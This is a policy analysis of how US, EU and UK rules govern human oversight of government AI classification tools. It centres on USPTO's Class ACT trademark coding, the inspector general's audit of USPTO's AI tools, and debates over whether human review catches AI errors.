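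The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets AI policy for federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

For Class ACT, the dispute would be over whether its codes are a "principal basis" for a decision. USPTO could reply that an examining attorney compares two logos and the codes only help to find them. OMB allows for this reply in a footnote, which says that AI can be part of a high-impact process without meeting the definition. But an attorney who searches for supermarkets and finds none will approve the delivery company's logo because of what the search returned. The missing code is then close to being the basis for the approval, although nobody intended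 it to be.

The USPTO's reply would probably succeed, because a logo can usually be found without relying on any single code. It would probably also succeed for C* labels, because they influence who examines a patent application but do not directly influence whether the inventor gets a patent.

Under the memorandum, a use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so USPTO couldn't avoid that label just by pointing to the employees who check the codes. The rule is sensible, given how many errors reviewers miss.

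Agencies decide for themselves whether an AI tool is high-impact. OMB presumes that certain categories are, and an official who disagrees about a tool in one of them must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can revisit any decision. For a tool outside those categories, much depends on whether anyone at the agency asks if it is high-impact.

Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). FedScoop puts the share at 12% of the inventory, down from roughly 16% for the equivalent categories in 2024. Most of the high-impact uses are at the Department of Veterans Affairs, while the Department of Health and Human Services and NASA labeled very few of theirs as high-impact. Some of this variation must reflect differences in what the agencies do, but agencies could also be labeling similar tools differently.

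### What the high-impact label would require

*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency has to test the tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor its performance, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and consult the people the tool affects.

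Some of these requirements would have made a difference to Class ACT. The impact assessment has to compare the AI's expected benefits with the agency's existing process, using metrics or qualitative analysis. USPTO would therefore have had to consider how the software's codes compare with those employees assign by hand, the comparison outsiders most need. The assessment also has to cover the quality of the data behind the tool. An agency that can't see inside a vendor's model still has to test it, for example by sending it queries and examining the answers.

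Other practices fit Class ACT less well. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, which discusses the rules for health care, agencies should build in fail-safes against significant harm and give people a timely human review if a high-impact decision hurts them. The obvious fail-safe for Class ACT would be to keep its codes out of the search system until an employee had checked them, but that would bring back some of the delay USPTO wanted to remove. As for appeals, the grocer can already ask for a missing code, but the delivery company, which relied on a search that missed the grocer's logo, hasn't received any decision it could appeal.

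The memorandum, dated April 3, 2025, gave agencies 365 days to document that they follow the seven practices. USPTO announced Class ACT on March 19, 2026, two weeks before that deadline. If the tool were high-impact and didn't comply, USPTO would have to stop using it or get a waiver from the chief AI officer, who can't delegate that decision. Pilot programs of limited scale and duration are exempt, but Class ACT is unlikely to qualify because USPTO has used it on 250,000 applications.

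OMB's clearest guidance on who is responsible applies beyond high-impact AI. Agencies must let trained, accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of each use. OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who also answer for the outcome of the work. For Class ACT, that suggests a manager in the trademark organization who understands the consequences of a missed conflict, rather than the employee who overlooked the supermarket.

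The seven practices don't include a test of whether human review works. An agency has to monitor the AI and train its operators, and according to Mondaq it should also assess how well those operators can manage the risks. It could plant errors and count how many the reviewers find, or give them an online course with a quiz. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for the missing tools that turn broad principles into procedures people can follow. A standard test for reviewers would be a useful such instrument.

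### Finding the tools in the public inventory

Each agency must publish an inventory of its AI uses at least once a year. USPTO told the inspector general that eight of its uses met the criteria for the 2024 inventory.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify some uses of commercial off-the-shelf products on a form instead of listing them separately, though they still had to list every high-impact use. The certifications were due on December 22, 2025, about three months before USPTO announced Class ACT. Government Executive reports that the combined inventory was last updated on April 14, 2026, so it could include Class ACT if the Commerce Department reported the tool during development or added it late. The 2026 edition is the first that should cover Class ACT as a working tool.

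The C* software is a simpler case. It isn't a commercial product, so the exception shouldn't apply, and the Commerce Department should list it.

An inventory entry can show the public that a tool exists and whether the agency considers it high-impact. If Commerce lists Class ACT as an ordinary use, outsiders will know that the seven practices don't bind USPTO, but they won't know how often the codes are wrong.

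The department is also short of staff for this work. It published its plan for following the memorandum, *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Epley, 2025), in September 2025. Three months later, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) reported that officials in the chief information officer's office were trying to meet OMB's deadlines with a 35% staffing shortfall.

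### The EU's exemption for sorting documents

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk areas, which include education, employment, law enforcement, migration, justice and access to essential services. The list covers software that helps an authority decide who qualifies for public assistance, but not trademark or patent examination, so an EU trademark office could run its own version of Class ACT without following the oversight rules. The rules mostly don't apply to customs offices either, because recital 59 (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) excludes tools for their administrative proceedings from the law enforcement category.

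Even in a listed area, Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify if it performs a "narrow procedural task". Recital 53 gives the examples of software that turns unstructured data into structured data, sorts incoming documents into categories, or looks for duplicates among a large number of applications. A company that relies on the exemption has to document its reasoning, and software that profiles people can't qualify.

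A benefits office could therefore use software to sort its mail into new claims, changes of address and appeals without following the high-risk rules. This is reasonable for most letters. But if the software files an appeal as a change of address, and the claimant loses benefits because nobody reads it in time, the narrow procedural task has affected the outcome. Patent routing has the same problem on a smaller scale.

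Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets the oversight rules for high-risk systems. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organization using the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

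Few laws recognize automation bias, but reviewers who are aware of it may still miss a machine's errors. The Act sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance. An office could meet the awareness requirement with a training session and an on-screen warning, without measuring how many errors its reviewers miss.

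The Act is more specific about how people must review remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although both still start from the system's suggested match.

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act shortly before then. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefit decisions, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

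### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when a law authorizes such decisions and protects the person's interests.

An organization cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, according to guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

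In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a debt. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA refused to explain its method fully and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

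By this reasoning, if Michigan's fraud program had operated under EU law, the benefit agency couldn't have defended itself by saying that an investigator handled some of the cases. A court would have asked how strongly the investigators relied on the program's findings.

Article 22 of the GDPR matters less for trademark codes. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it might cover a grocer who trades under their own name but not a corporation. The missing supermarket code also leads to a favorable decision about the delivery company, not a decision about the grocer, who may not hear about it for months. Article 22 assumes that the affected person knows someone has made a decision about them, but an omission in a search index usually gives them no notice.

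The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act permits more automated decisions than the old rule did, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. It also lets people learn about a significant automated decision, comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

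Parliament didn't define "meaningful" in detail. Anyone applying the test has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. An official who approves 200 recommendations an hour presumably isn't meaningfully involved. An official who reads each file for five minutes probably is, even if they miss half the errors, because the test is whether a person could and did influence the result, not whether they improved it.

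Under both the EU and UK versions, the organization must be able to show that it complies with the law. This rightly puts the burden on the organization, but it only has to show that a person took part, which it could do with a staffing plan and a training manual.

### The 2025 audit of USPTO's AI tools

None of these rules made USPTO publish evidence that its reviewers catch errors. The closest thing to an outside check on how the office manages AI is the April 2025 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. USPTO had six AI tools in use when the audit began in March 2024. The auditors tested two in detail: the patent classification tool, which USPTO only partly put into use, and a tool that helps examiners search for earlier inventions. The auditors considered information up to October 2024, so they didn't look at Class ACT.

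Auditors measured USPTO against a 2021 Government Accountability Office framework, which calls for agencies to set measurable objectives for an AI system before building it. USPTO had goals for both tools but no specific, measurable objectives. For the new version of the classification tool, a 2022 project charter defined success partly as an "overall efficient and cost-effective system". That criterion specified no cost or error rate, so it gave no way to tell whether the tool had failed.

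USPTO's search tool had cost about $71.5 million by July 2024. The office tracked how many examiners used it but not whether their searches improved. One official told the auditors that the office had broadly defined success as releasing the tool. Among respondents to the auditors' survey who had used the two search features, 40% were satisfied with one and 36% with the other.

The auditors also couldn't trace the tools' technical specifications to their goals. For example, USPTO said it chose certain models for the search tool because they "address issues of breadth and depth", but it had no measurable objective for either, so it couldn't check whether the models delivered them. To make a classification tool's requirements traceable, the office could start from the goal that examiners find conflicting logos, set a minimum recall for design codes, and then choose a confidence threshold that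 achieves it.

USPTO had no plan for managing risks specific to AI. It relied on its usual process for authorizing computer systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity and privacy. A tool can pass a security review and still leave the supermarket code off every abstract logo. In December 2024, USPTO's risk council rated all the AI-related risks in its register as low severity. Those ratings may have been right, but USPTO had little basis for judging how serious a tool's failures were because it hadn't defined how well the tool should work.

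The auditors also found that the people responsible for the two tools understood their roles, and they credited USPTO with setting up an AI oversight council in January 2024. The gaps arose partly because the government had issued little guidance on AI when USPTO began these projects.

### What USPTO did about the recommendations

USPTO accepted all five recommendations but maintained that its AI practices were among the most robust in the federal government. It said it keeps new frontier AI capabilities off by default and enables them case by case, often with conditions. It also said it was waiting for the new administration's guidance before deciding on further steps to manage AI risks. That guidance was issued ten days later as M-25-21.

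The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) still listed all five recommendations as unimplemented in September 2025. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) listed two as unimplemented at the end of March 2026.

| Recommendation | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set measurable objectives for future AI systems and trace them to specifications | Unimplemented | No longer listed |
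| Set measurable objectives for the two tools in the audit | Unimplemented | Unimplemented |
| Involve users and the public earlier in projects | Unimplemented | Unimplemented |
| Create an AI-specific risk management plan | Unimplemented | No longer listed |
| Apply AI-specific risk management to the two tools | Unimplemented | No longer listed |

USPTO has apparently changed its policies and written a risk plan, but nearly a year after the audit it still hadn't finished defining success for the two tools the auditors examined. Defining success is harder because someone has to set a numerical target that the tool might then fail to meet.

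The first recommendation concerns future systems, so it should help with tools like Class ACT. But USPTO announced Class ACT in the same six months that the recommendation came off the list, so it must have planned the tool earlier. The office may have set measurable objectives for Class ACT anyway. If so, publishing them would be an easy way to show that the new policy works.

USPTO responded to the recommendation about involving the public by promising to keep discussing automatic patent classification with its patent advisory committee, but the committee hasn't met since.

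As of March 2026, the office had not implemented any of the six recommendations from the inspector general's August 2025 audit of its checks on patent examiners' work. But the 2023 audit of patent classification is on neither list, so the inspector general seems to consider that work complete.

An inspector general can publish findings and keep an item on a list sent to Congress, but can't order an agency to set an error limit. Inspector general audits have still produced most of the public evidence about how USPTO's patent tools perform. No comparable audit of the trademark tools has appeared.

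### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

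Green argues that all three approaches depend on people judging when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. If so, the policies don't protect anyone from bad algorithms, and they make those algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any complaint about accuracy by promising that a person will check. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

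Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency couldn't go ahead without approval through a democratic process.

His description closely fits the announcement of Class ACT. USPTO called the tool's accuracy high and promised that employees would still review the output, but it didn't publish figures for accuracy or review. A reader could easily take the promise of review as a reason not to worry about accuracy.

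But the evidence on coding doesn't fully support Green's objection, which is strongest for missing codes and weakest for obviously wrong ones. When the software is good, a reviewer who catches only a third of its errors can still leave better records than a person working alone. Many coding errors are also easier to judge than a prediction about whether someone will commit a crime.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) accept much of the evidence but draw different conclusions. In *Humans in the Loop*, they point out that people in these systems do other jobs besides correcting errors. A person can explain a decision, treat the claimant with respect, keep things running when the software fails, or slow down a process that moves too fast. On this view, lawmakers should specify which job they want done and give the person the means to do it. This is a good argument for benefit decisions, where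 a claimant may reasonably want to talk to someone. It is less helpful for trademark codes such as 07.03.06, where nobody's dignity is at stake and the only good reason for an employee to check the code is to make it more accurate.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In the first, the decision doesn't exist until a person acts, as when the grocer approves a suggested description. In the second, a person can correct a decision that already stands, as when staff check Class ACT's codes. Laux proposes that institutions should distrust the overseers as well as the AI, by making overseers justify their decisions, rotating them and letting others review their work. This would answer part of Green's objection, because somebody would notice if the reviewers were approving everything, but it also costs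 more.

Another response is to define what effective oversight needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four conditions: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to stay attentive, and suitable intentions. A USPTO employee with the grocer's record open can change the codes and see the drawing. If the office expects 150 records an hour, attention is the condition most likely to fail, and the manager is responsible for that failure.

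Green's burden of proof still applies despite these replies. If good oversight depends on design, staffing and incentives, an agency should be able to show that its own oversight works. The Bureau of Labor Statistics came close to this standard with its test of injury coding. But requiring a democratic vote before an office can automate design codes seems excessive. For a tool like that, publishing the test results before launch and inviting comments would probably be enough.

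### Records that make responsibility traceable

Whichever rule applies, nobody can find out what went wrong with the grocer's record unless the office kept a history of it. The table uses invented entries to show what USPTO's promised logs would need to record for design codes.

| What to record | KWIK PANTRY entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 1.3, with the prompt and code manual then in use | Staff can find other records that share the same fault |
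| Original suggestion | Star, plain rectangles, two rectangles, eagle | The office can still measure the software's errors after someone has corrected them |
| Reviewer | Employee 482 | The office can compare reviewers and find who needs training |
| Change | Eagle code deleted, nothing added | It shows what the reviewer caught and what got through |
| Reason | "No eagle in drawing" | A later reviewer can tell a correction from a difference of opinion |
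| Time | Assigned April 1, opened May 6, closed after 20 seconds | The office can tell which codes were searchable on a given day |

The original suggestion is the easiest part of the record to lose. If the system keeps only the latest code, an employee's correction erases the one Class ACT suggested, and the record looks as though it was always right. The office then can't calculate how often the software is wrong.

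The log also needs an entry when a reviewer changes nothing. Without one, an unchanged record could mean either that an employee checked it and agreed or that nobody opened it. The log should note whether the reviewer saw the software's codes before or after listing the elements of the drawing.

People are most likely to leave out their reasons, as many patent examiners did in their C* challenges. A short menu with options such as "not in drawing", "not prominent" and "wrong section of the manual" would take a second to use, and the answers would be easier to count than free text.

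Missing records can make it impossible to audit a decision. In March 2026, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General reported on how the Census Bureau had chosen the test sites for its next census. The bureau described its method as innovative and data-driven, but it couldn't produce documents showing the judgments and assumptions behind the choice, so the inspector general couldn't verify how it had selected the sites.

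The time entries would let USPTO reconstruct what the delivery company could have found. The company searched on April 10, and the examiner searched in October. If the log shows that the supermarket code was missing on both dates, the coding error explains why neither found the grocer's picture. If someone added the code in May, the examiner should have found the picture, and the office needs to review the examiner's search instead, which also requires keeping the search terms and results.

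Logs have to last until someone needs them. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months would be far too short for a trademark office, because the grocer might not see the delivery company's van until two years after the faulty search, and can generally seek cancellation for five years after registration. The office should keep its coding history at least that long, and a few codes and time stamps take up very little storage.

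A log can also make the wrong person look responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people often blame the nearest human operator for an automated system's failure, even when that operator had little control over it. The entry for employee 482 shows a 20-second review that missed two codes, but not that the office had assigned the employee 1,200 records that day or that the software had been missing supermarkets for weeks. The log should include the workload, and the office should separately record who set the quota, who approved the confidence threshold, and who accepted the risk of releasing codes before review.
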